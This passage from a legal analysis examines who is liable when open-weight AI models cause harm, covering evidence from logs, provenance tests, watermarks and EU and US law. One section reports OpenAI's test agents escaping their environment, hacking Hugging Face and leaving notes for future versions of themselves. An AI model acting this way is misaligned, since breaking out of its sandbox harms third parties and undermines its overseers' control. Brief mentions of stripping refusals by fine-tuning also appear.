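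Even a complete log identifies only an account, which the criminal may have stolen or opened under a false name. In October 2025 Forbes reported what it called the first known American warrant requiring OpenAI to identify a user from prompts. A person suspected of running child-abuse websites had shared their ChatGPT prompts with an undercover agent. Investigators appear to have identified the suspect anyway, from other details they had inadvertently revealed to the agent.

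Logs are more valuable when somebody reads them while the crime is still happening. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) mentions the state-sponsored hackers who used Claude to try to break into American government systems. Anthropic noticed the activity on its own service, banned the accounts and warned the targets. Nobody could have done this if the hackers had been running a private copy of an open model.

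A seized laptop can provide better evidence than a service log. It may hold the saved conversations, any modified version of the model, and the model file itself, which investigators can identify exactly by its hash. But to seize the laptop, the police must first find the suspect, which a service log can help them do.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took days to learn that it was responsible. It had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and the agents looked for the answers outside the test environment. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

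Hugging Face detected the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and described it publicly on 16 July. It had a log of more than 17,000 events from its side of the attack. Closed models' filters blocked its requests to analyse the log because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face therefore ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. But in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face acknowledged that it still did not know which model the attacker had used, or even whether it was hosted or open-weight.

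OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity on the company's internal systems, but OpenAI did not yet connect it with the breach. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the discovery of that connection to 20 July, when staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its own investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that OpenAI announced on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, that its models were responsible.

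Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, writes that OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The technical report attributes more of the discovery to OpenAI's investigation. In both accounts, the companies established the link by comparing their records.

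Earlier records did not help because OpenAI did not act on them. In late May, an internal team saw models reaching the open internet, and an alert in June did not stop the tests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI still holds most of the evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI moved the research model's weights into restricted storage, so outsiders can examine that model only with OpenAI's help. OpenAI did let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, review both models' behaviour.

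In early August, fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). They wanted any notes the agent had left "for future versions of itself" (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*), and California issued one in September.

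California sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of answering the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and of withholding details of other incidents (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If California's account is right, even a state with subpoena powers can struggle to get a closed developer's records, and a private victim would probably find it harder.

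The breach differs from ordinary misuse because OpenAI was running the agents itself. OpenAI had no customer to identify, and it had more reason to guard its records than a company whose service a stranger had abused. But if a stranger had run an open model on private machines, Hugging Face could have had the same 17,000 events and no company records to compare them with.

### Running the model again

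With an open model, investigators can use an exact copy of the original release to try to recreate what happened, as the expert witness does in the pharmacy case. This works well when somebody has kept the conversation and the settings, and less well otherwise.

The settings can matter more than the model. They include a product builder's hidden instructions, the surrounding software and the tools the model can use. After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it during the same kind of hacking exercise. With the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT service, the attack rate could fall more than a hundredfold. An expert who guesses the settings wrongly could therefore clear a dangerous model or blame a harmless one. An agent is even harder to retest, because its actions also depend on websites and other agents that may have changed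 since.

Random sampling also makes it hard to trace an output to a model. If a model wrote a 200-token program and gave each token it chose a probability of 0.9, the chance that it would write exactly the same program again is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. A failure to reproduce the program is therefore almost no evidence that the model didn't write it.

An expert who has the weights, however, can calculate how likely each candidate model was to write the program. If one model would have given each of the program's 200 tokens a probability of 0.9 and another 0.85, the first was (0.9 ÷ 0.85)²⁰⁰, or about 90,000, times as likely to produce it, because small differences multiply over a long text. But the calculation depends on the prompt, which the expert may have to guess, and it can mislead if the attacker edited the program afterwards.

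The attacker may also have modified the model. If so, the published file differs from the one used in the attack, and the attacker may have the only copy of the modified version.

### How missing evidence rewards the riskier release

Ramakrishnan worries that, because of these gaps in the evidence, the need to prove causation rewards developers for publishing their weights. He replies that courts can count that choice against them under negligence law.

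An example with invented figures shows how much of the objection the reply answers. An attack causes $100 million of harm. If the developer offered the model only through an API, the victims have an 80% chance of proving from the logs that the attacker used the model. If it published the weights, they have a 10% chance. There is a 20% chance that a jury would find the API release careless, and a 60% chance that it would find the open release careless.

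| Legal rule | Expected cost of API release | Expected cost of open release |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 0.8 × $100m = $80m | 0.1 × $100m = $10m |
| Negligence | 0.2 × 0.8 × $100m = $16m | 0.6 × 0.1 × $100m = $6m |
| Negligence, with easier proof against a careless developer | $16m | 0.6 × 0.3 × $100m = $18m |

Negligence narrows the gap from $70 million to $10 million, but open release is still cheaper. It becomes the more expensive choice only in the last row, where the court accepts weaker proof of causation against a developer that was careless in publishing. (If open release also made an attack more likely, its expected cost would rise under every rule.)

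American courts sometimes accept weaker proof of causation. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. The judge, Guido Calabresi, reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan adds that judges tend to be more lenient about causation when the evidence of negligence is strong.

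In *Zuchowicz*, though, everyone knew which drug the patient had taken and who had prescribed it. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior argues that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining its software, but there too the court knows which car it was. The victim of an anonymous attack has to persuade the court that a particular model was involved. Evidence that its developer was careless does little to show this, especially if the developers of rival models were careless too.

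### A hypothetical: three models and one attack

Criminals shut down a hospital's computers and cause $10 million of damage. Investigators recover the attack code but never find the attackers. Experts agree that one of three open AI models wrote the code. Model A accounts for 45% of the three models' combined use, model B for 30% and model C for 25%.

In an ordinary civil case, the hospital must show that its claim against a developer is more likely true than not, which means a probability above 50%. If the shares are its only evidence, none of its claims against the three developers reaches that level, so the hospital recovers nothing, even if it can prove all three were careless.

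A service log could change this. If A were available only through its developer's API, and the log contained a request that produced the same code a day before the attack, the hospital would have strong evidence against A. If complete logs contained no such request, they would rule out A. B's share of the remaining use would then be 30 ÷ 55, or about 55%, which would strengthen the hospital's case against B.

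A court might still refuse to rely on such a figure. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a driver said a bus had forced her off the road at night, and only one company had a licence to run buses on that street. The Massachusetts court held that the odds alone were not enough to show the bus belonged to that company.

Running the models again would give the hospital evidence about the code itself. If B were ten times as likely as A or C to write this code, B's probability would be (10 × 30) ÷ (45 + 10 × 30 + 25), or about 81%. That would be well above the threshold, provided the experts had guessed the prompt and settings correctly.

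Market-share liability would let the hospital recover damages without identifying the model. California's Supreme Court introduced it in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell later developed tumours that she blamed on it. Some 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and decades later she could not show whose pills her mother had taken. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had made a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took.

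In the hospital's case, the developers of A, B and C would pay $4.5 million, $3 million and $2.5 million respectively. If the hospital could not collect from C's developer because it was abroad, the hospital would probably get $7.5 million, because California's courts later held that each company owes only its own share. Over many attacks, each developer would pay for roughly the harm its model had caused, as long as the model's share of ordinary use matched its share of attacks.

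That condition may not hold. Criminals might prefer C because its refusals are easy to remove. C might then account for half of all attacks but only a quarter of use. A's developer would pay for some of C's harm, and C's developer would have less reason to improve its safeguards. The shares are also uncertain, since repositories' download counts don't show how often people use their copies or pass them on.

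Courts have often refused to extend *Sindell* to products that are not interchangeable. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with handguns sued the manufacturers for careless marketing, although they had not found most of the guns. New York's highest court rejected market-share liability partly because guns are not identical and the manufacturers had marketed them differently. AI models also differ in their abilities and safeguards, and criminals choose among them, so the hospital's case looks more like the handgun case than the DES one.

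### Ancestry tests and repository records

An ancestry test checks whether one model derives from another. It could show that the pharmacy's chatbot runs on a modified version of a particular open model. Investigators need either the suspect model's weights or a way to send it questions, so the test cannot help the hospital, which has only the attack code.

The most reliable tests of whether two models are related compare their weights. Developers start training from random numbers, so the weights of two models trained separately should be no more alike than chance would produce, while a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, compared all 210 possible pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. They designed another test for cases where someone has deliberately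 disguised the relationship, though it does not give an exact probability of error. A match shows that two models are related, but not which came first or whether the dangerous behaviour came from the parent. The tests also miss a model trained from scratch on another model's answers, because the two do not share weights.

Investigators who can only query a suspect model can check whether its answers match the supposed parent's more often than unrelated models' answers do. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) tried this on more than 600 models in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. Of the relationships their test identified, 90% to 95% were real, and it found 80% to 90% of all the real ones. The largest models they tested had 4 billion weights, so accuracy could differ for today's leading models. Heavy fine-tuning can hide a relationship, and if the true parent isn't among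 the candidates, the test can lead investigators to the wrong relative.

Repositories also record which models were built from others. On Hugging Face, an uploader can name the model they started from, and the site then displays the two as parent and child. Anyone can read this record without running a test, but it depends on the uploader's honesty, and there seems to be no good measure of how often uploaders leave out the parent or name the wrong one. In 2024, a student team from Stanford released Llama3-V as its own work. Users noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a Chinese model. The Chinese developers had used unpublished data to teach their model to read ancient characters from bamboo strips, and they found that Llama3-V could read them too. Two of the students apologised and withdrew the model.

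Repository records could be most useful for finding modifiers. If the pharmacy downloaded its model from a public page, the repository's records may show which account uploaded it and when. They won't identify the modifier if that account was anonymous or if the modifier passed the files on privately.

### Watermarks

A watermark could help the hospital because it is in the text or code itself. One common design uses a secret key and the preceding text to split the vocabulary in half before the model chooses each token. The model then slightly favours one half. A reader won't notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens.

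In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 100 should come from the favoured half, and the count will usually be within about 14 of that. A count of 140 would happen by chance less than once in ten million texts. The test requires the key and enough text, but not access to the model.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) asked people to paraphrase watermarked text for *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*. The researchers could still detect the watermark, but needed an average of 800 tokens to do so with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Watermarks are harder to detect in short messages and in text where the model has little choice of words. Computer code is often like this, which makes detection harder in the hospital's case. Someone may also imitate a watermark to cast suspicion on another model.

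Anyone who runs an open model privately can leave such a watermark out, so researchers have tried training watermarks into the weights instead. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested existing methods and found that none reliably survived common modifications such as fine-tuning and compression. Tse and colleagues expect the lack of reliable labels to make harms harder to trace. A watermark normally identifies the model, not the user, so investigators would still need an account record or a seized computer to find the person.

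### Testing whether tracing works

Blind trials would show whether investigators can trace the output of open models. One team would use a range of open models, some modified, to write harmless programs and messages. A second team would receive only what a victim would normally have, and would either name the model or say it could not tell. Results for modified models would matter most, because serious criminals are likely to use them. The trials should also include models missing from the second team's list, to see whether the team wrongly names a similar one. If the team named a model 300 times without a mistake, the organisers could be about 95% confident that it would be wrong less than 1% of the time when it named one.

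Police files would be a better source for studying how often investigators find the person, as opposed to the model. Researchers could compare similar crimes committed with closed services and with private copies of open models, and record how often the police identified the offender and what evidence they used. If the police solve most cases of both kinds through payments, stolen goods and careless messages, the missing logs matter less than opponents of open release fear. But if the police solve far fewer cases involving private copies, and investigators also fail the blind trials, victims of anonymous attacks will seldom be able to sue a developer unless the law stops requiring them to identify the model.

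## Who is liable in law when an open model causes harm

Sometimes the victim knows which AI system caused the harm. Suppose a software firm downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on old patient records and sells it to a private urgent-care clinic as a triage assistant. The clinic uses it to decide who needs a doctor first. A woman with chest pain types in her symptoms and is placed in the routine queue. While she waits, she has a heart attack that permanently damages her heart. She could sue the clinic, the firm or the model's developer. Her chances against the developer depend on where she lives and, in Europe and the United States, on why the developer published the model.

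### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the European market after 8 December 2026. If a defective product injures someone, its manufacturer must pay, even if it was careful. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A developer cannot escape liability by listing everything that might go wrong, so published warnings protect it less than they would in a negligence case.

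Under the Directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use purely for work, or the loss of private data. The patient in the pharmacy case would qualify. The pensioner who lost $40,000 to a scammer would not, because the loss was purely financial. The hospital whose computers criminals shut down would not qualify either, because it is an organisation.

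The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial ...". Uploading software to a public repository does not by itself count as commercial, and non-profit organisations normally fall outside the rules. The Directive does cover suppliers who charge for the software or collect users' personal data for purposes other than improving its security or compatibility. When a company builds excluded software into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteer who wrote the software, is liable for defects in it. The triage firm would therefore have to compensate the patient even if the fault lay in a model it had downloaded for free.

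Liability is less clear when a business gives a model away. Moonshot and Alibaba publish weights for free and also sell access to their models. The Directive covers commercial supply "whether in return for payment or free of charge", and its preamble cites products handed out in a sponsorship campaign. A court could well see free weights as advertising for the paid service. The companies could answer that the preamble's examples of commercial open-source supply involve a price or personal data, and that downloading the weights requires neither.

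Each member state has to write the Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith who write for companies defending such claims, counted three countries that had finished by September (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and found no public sign of progress in five others, including Spain. The German parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the governing coalition announced in a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), that the law had passed. In a country that misses the deadline, the patient cannot rely directly on the Directive against a private company. Judges there have to apply the existing national law and interpret it in line with the Directive as far as its wording allows.

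The old rules also still apply to anything already on the market. If a company published its weights in October 2026, the 1985 law governs claims against that company, even if the firm's assistant went on sale the following year and falls under the new law.

### Whether weights alone count as open source

A developer might first argue that weights are not a product, but this will probably fail, at least once somebody has built the weights into a working assistant. In the argument's favour, the preamble to the Directive excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book or "the mere source code of software", and a file of weights is a long list of numbers that does nothing until a program runs it. But the Directive covers the design file for a 3D-printed object, because the file contains what the printer needs to make the object, and weights determine a chatbot's answers in much the same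 way.

It is harder to say whether weights released without training data or code are "free and open-source software". The preamble describes software whose "source code is openly shared" and which anyone may run, copy, study, change and pass on. A permissive licence lets people do most of this with weights alone, and people who modify models usually work on the weights anyway. But nobody can rebuild the model from its weights or fully study how it came to behave as it does. The Open Source Initiative's definition would exclude most such releases because they lack information about the training data.

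A court might borrow a test from the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The Act eases some requirements for openly licensed models if their developers publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. Developers do not have to publish the training data. However, the Directive does not refer to this test, and European courts usually read exceptions narrowly.

Whether a model counts as "open source" may matter less than the argument over the term suggests. Under the Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it never placed its product on the market, which by definition requires commercial supply. A university that publishes weights purely for research should therefore escape liability even if a court decides that its model is not open source. The Directive does cover a company that publishes a model as part of its business, even if the company releases all the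 data and code. In most cases, the court will only need to decide whether the release was commercial.

### Who answers for a modified model in Europe

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, takes on a manufacturer's liability. Where product safety rules do not define "substantial", the Directive requires that the change both alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and create a new hazard or make an existing one worse.

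Turning a general chatbot into a triage assistant changes its purpose and creates a new hazard. But if the developer had foreseen medical fine-tuning in its risk assessment, the change might not count as substantial. A developer that carefully assesses how others will adapt its model could then find it harder to avoid responsibility for the adaptations. The firm that adapted the model would be liable in any case, because it made the assistant.

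A modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part of the product it did not change. This rule makes sense for a refurbished washing machine with a new door, but fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in areas the modifier never meant to affect, so there may be no unchanged part. The triage firm would have to show that the original model made the same mistake.

The developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model. It loses this defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control, and the Directive defines control to include modifications that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". Open licences permit anyone to modify the model, so the patient could argue that the developer consented in advance to the firm's fine-tuning and cannot use the defence.

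I would not expect her to win on that point.

If a general licence amounted to control, almost every change to open software would be within the original maker's control, and the rule on modifiers would almost never apply to such software. The preamble also states that a manufacturer does not consent to the addition of a component merely by leaving it technically possible or failing to forbid it. However, a licence that expressly grants permission goes further than failing to forbid something, and no court has ruled on the point.

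If the developer and the firm are both liable, the patient can collect the full amount from either and leave them to divide it between themselves. If the developer is outside the European Union, the patient can also sue the product's importer or the developer's official representative in Europe, but a model that people download may have neither. A distributor becomes liable if nobody in Europe can be identified as responsible and it fails to name its supplier within a month. It is unclear whether a repository such as Hugging Face counts as a distributor, because online platforms that act only as intermediaries keep a separate exemption.

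### Proving a defect in a European court

The patient has to prove that the assistant was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The Directive gives her several kinds of help:

- Once she has made a plausible case, the court can order a defendant to hand over relevant evidence in a form she can understand, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
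- The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Lacking a legally required logging system is one example.
- If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works.

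The defendant can try to rebut each presumption. A developer of an open model might argue that proof is not excessively difficult, since the patient's expert can download the weights and test them. Openness would then slightly disadvantage the patient, although having the weights seldom explains why a model made a particular mistake. Lanphear and colleagues report that Finland and Sweden have left the word "excessive" out of their draft laws, and doubt that the Directive allows this. The omission could make the presumption easier to obtain.

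These disclosure rules apply between the parties to a lawsuit. The Directive leaves it to national law to decide when third parties must disclose evidence, so a university that is exempt from liability under the Directive may also be exempt from its disclosure orders.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act sets duties that companies must meet before anyone is hurt, and regulators enforce them with fines. It does not compensate patients, but if a company breaks one of the Act's safety rules, that could help a patient prove a defect under the Directive.

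The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or must meet its transparency rules, for example because they interact directly with people. Nobel and colleagues think these exceptions leave the exemption largely meaningless in practice. The exemption would not help the triage firm, because the Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use.

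Under a separate exemption, developers of open general-purpose models do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or supply information to companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a model does not qualify if its licence allows only research or restricts companies with many users.

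Nobel and colleagues consider this relief too small to encourage openness. It also has an awkward effect on liability, because a firm building on a closed model is entitled to information from the developer, while a firm building on an exempt open model gets only what the developer chose to publish, which may be little more than the weights.

Modifiers can take on a developer's duties too, but few will. Gomes explains that under the guidelines, only a significant modification makes someone the provider of a new model. As a rule of thumb, that means one that uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Gomes objects that removing a model's refusals may take only a few dozen examples and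 a few minutes, so the most dangerous changes fall far below the threshold.

The Directive has no such threshold. A company that strips a model's refusals and sells the result may well have made a substantial modification, however little computing it used. Probably neither law would cover an anonymous hobbyist who gives the same model away. The triage firm has duties under both laws, because a company that turns a general model into a high-risk system becomes its provider under the AI Act.

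Some of those duties are not yet in force. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the AI omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, weakened the Act and delayed a core part of it. In August, Axios reported that the more consequential rules for high-risk systems were still to come. Until they apply, the patient cannot use a breach of the Act's logging requirements to establish a defect.

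In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a second liability law, the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022 to help victims prove claims based on carelessness. Those are the only claims a patient is likely to have against a non-commercial developer, so the withdrawal matters most where the new Product Liability Directive does not apply. Stanciuc reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for AI liability rules again in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on the omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

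### Negligence and product liability in the United States

Ramakrishnan argues that American negligence law, which comes mostly from state courts, applies to a free release as much as to a paid one, because people generally have a duty to take reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. In one of his examples, a developer does not test an open model properly, so the model encourages self-harm, and a teenager downloads it. The teenager can sue for negligence whatever the developer's motive for publishing the model, unless a court makes an exception on policy grounds.

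Courts sometimes extend this duty to crimes by other people. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's Supreme Court recognised a duty to guard anthrax against theft and criminal use. He also argues that a developer could not excuse itself by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour, since releasing an uncontrollable model may itself be careless. He found no developer that had used this defence when answering a complaint about a model's dangerous behaviour; they all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

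The patient also has to show that the carelessness caused the injury, which is harder than showing that the model caused it. If the developer failed to warn that fine-tuning could weaken the model's medical judgement, she must show that a warning would have made a difference. Many courts presume that people would have heeded an adequate warning. Without that presumption or something like it, she would have to prove how the firm would have responded to a warning.

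American product liability covers people who sell or otherwise commercially distribute a product, so Ramakrishnan thinks it almost certainly does not reach a developer with no commercial motive. The American Law Institute's summary of product liability law, which many courts follow, includes businesses that give products away to promote something else they sell. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its other services might therefore be covered, though Ramakrishnan calls this only arguable.

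Ramakrishnan argues against extending product liability to people who distribute models without a commercial motive. Product liability applies to every commercial distributor in the chain, not only the manufacturer. If courts ignored commercial motive, a hobbyist who put a defective free model into a free app could also be liable for its defects. Courts could make an exception for hobbyists, but he fears that a growing list of exceptions would make the law unpredictable. Under negligence law, courts can already consider what care was reasonable for a hobbyist or for a large company.

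For the patient, the two kinds of claim may differ less than they seem to. American courts commonly decide whether a product's design is defective by weighing its risks against its benefits, which is close to asking whether the designer was careless, even though lawyers often call product liability strict. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by Axios, thinks courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose true strict liability on its makers.

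The law is also unsettled on whether AI is a product. In the leading case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, rather than about the ideas or expressions in it. She also let a claim proceed against Google as an alleged component maker, because Garcia said Google had played a substantial part in integrating its models into the app.

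The ruling would help the patient against the triage firm, which sold a finished application. It helps less against the developer of an open model, who published a file and usually has no part in what others build with it. The ruling also came from a trial court at an early stage of the case, and other courts need not follow it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court will review it. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have disagreed about other software too. A Missouri appeal court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in 2025. In 2023, a California judge held that social media platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims against them.

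### What a licence can disclaim

Open licences typically offer a model "as is" and disclaim all liability. Choi (2025) explains in *Tainted Source Code* that since the mid-1990s American courts have mostly left software disputes to contract law, particularly when the only loss is financial. Such a disclaimer might well prevent the triage firm from recovering its lost sales from the developer.

The patient never accepted the licence, so it does not bind her. Courts are also less willing to let contract terms settle cases of physical injury like hers. In Europe, the Directive forbids manufacturers to limit their liability to an injured person by contract. But if a customer builds a small company's software into a product, the Directive lets the two agree that the customer will not recover from the company any damages it has to pay.

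A licence can still serve as evidence. If it forbids medical use, the developer can argue that it neither intended nor expected anyone to build a triage assistant with the model. This argument is weak if hospitals are known to use the model anyway, and weaker still if the developer advertises the model's score on a medical test.

### American statutes and bills

California came close to making developers responsible for some modified versions of their models. Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care against critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. That duty would have covered copies that other people had fine-tuned, unless the fine-tuning was itself very large and cost more than $10 million.

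Nobel and colleagues consider the bill unfair to open developers because it would have required them to monitor and control versions they had deliberately released. The criticism is partly right, since a developer would have had to consider before release what others might do to its model, which is harder when the weights are public. But the bill required reasonable care rather than a guarantee, and the shutdown requirement in its final text covered only the copies a developer controlled. The bill would not have helped the triage patient, whose injury is far too small to qualify.

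California has since passed narrower laws. One, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not give injured people a new right to sue. Another prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It applies to the developer, the firm and the clinic, though each can still argue that it was careful or that somebody else was at fault.

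Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, from senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers in federal court. It would also treat a company that substantially modifies a system as a developer. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits over mistakes by AI that doctors and other professionals use, if the developers publish details of the model's design and limits. That protection might leave the triage patient with a claim only against the clinic.

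Neither bill has become law. In August 2026 Axios described the Take It Down Act, which targets intimate images published without consent, as the main federal law specific to AI. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

### Whether open source deserves special treatment

Choi argues against special treatment by comparing donated code to donated food and blood. Traditional American law applies the same standard to someone who gives away spoiled food as to someone who sells it. Lawmakers later gave donors partial protection to encourage giving. A 1996 federal law shields people who donate food in good faith unless they are grossly negligent or intend harm, and most states exempt blood banks from strict liability but not from negligence. Choi wants similar rules for donated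 code.

His case for liability begins with how much depends on such code. Audits have found open-source components in 96% of the software examined, and volunteers maintain many of the projects. In 2024 an attacker secretly added a backdoor to XZ Utils, a compression tool installed on hundreds of millions of computers, after spending years gaining the trust of its only maintainer. Another volunteer noticed just in time. The example supports both sides of the argument, because the threat of lawsuits might make an unpaid maintainer more careful or make him quit. It is also a poor guide to how liability would affect companies such as Alibaba and Meta, which have lawyers, testing teams and a business reason to publish.

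Atkinson likewise wants one standard for open and closed models, except in genuine non-commercial research. He finds little evidence that open models benefit society more than closed ones, and argues that supporters too readily equate open release with scientific research.

Wu (2026) argues in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* that liability for AI should generally depend on fault, and that a provider should not automatically escape liability because a user directly caused the harm. Wu would exempt a small group of developers, those whose systems are non-commercial and fully open, while accepting that openness may increase misuse. Models with only their weights published would not qualify, which excludes most well-known open models.

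Nobel and colleagues start from the principle of equal treatment, under which open developers should face no more liability than closed ones. They would place liability on organisations rather than individual contributors, and would expect more of large companies than of universities. But they also praise the European exclusion for non-commercial software, which treats open developers more favourably than closed ones.

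These scholars mostly agree that openness does not excuse a developer from liability for a commercial release. They disagree about careless developers with no business interest, such as a university that publishes a fully open model after skipping an obvious safety test. Choi would let a court hold the university to ordinary care, unless lawmakers had created a limited protection like the one for food donors. Wu would exempt it from liability. The food donation rule seems a sensible compromise because it would protect a university that made an honest mistake, but not one that knew its model gave dangerous advice and published it anyway.

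Whether or not the developer is held liable, someone decided to use the model with patients. Nobel and colleagues would place a "duty to inquire" on that party, and the duty would grow with the risk. A company using a model to suggest film titles might only need to read the model card, while one using it for triage would need a thorough evaluation and would have to keep up with public bug reports and research. Models could carry standard risk labels, like those on consumer products, so that builders know which uses are unsuitable.

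The proposal does not require every user to carry out a technical audit, because that would discourage people from choosing open models. Its weakness is that it relies on what developers write. Many model cards contain only a general warning, and a firm that reads one carefully learns almost nothing about how the model handles chest pain. For a use as dangerous as triage, a duty to test the model would protect patients better than a duty to read its documentation.

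### The clinic's triage assistant under both systems

In every version of the case, the patient's simplest claim is against the software firm. In Europe, the firm is the assistant's manufacturer, so she must prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the firm was careless. In the United States, she can claim that the firm tested the assistant negligently and, if the court accepts that the assistant is a product, that its design was defective. Her claim against the clinic would normally depend on whether its staff were careless, for instance by letting the assistant decide without a nurse checking. If the clinic had built the assistant itself, European law would treat it as the manufacturer.

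The firm should have the fine-tuned weights, its training examples and its test results. The clinic or the firm should have the record of what the patient typed. How the developer supplied the original model mainly affects the claim against the developer.

| How the developer supplied the model | Claim against the developer in Europe | Claim against the developer in the United States | Who can test the original model |
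|---|---|---|---|
| Free, non-commercial | Carelessness, under national law | Negligence | Anyone |
| Free, commercial | Product liability, if free weights count as commercial supply | Negligence and arguably product liability | Anyone |
| Closed API | Product liability | Negligence, and product liability if the model is a product | Developer, or others with its permission or a court order |

Suppose a university published the model for non-commercial research. In both America and Europe, the patient has to prove that the university was careless and that this contributed to her injury. The university can answer that it never offered a medical product and that the firm should have tested what it sold. She may need the university's internal records to show that it knew of a danger. An American court can order outsiders to hand over documents, while in Europe her right to them depends on the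 country.

She may not need to claim against the university if the firm can pay. If the firm has gone bankrupt, she can claim only against the clinic and, with difficulty, the university. European countries may set up compensation funds for such victims, but the Directive does not require them to.

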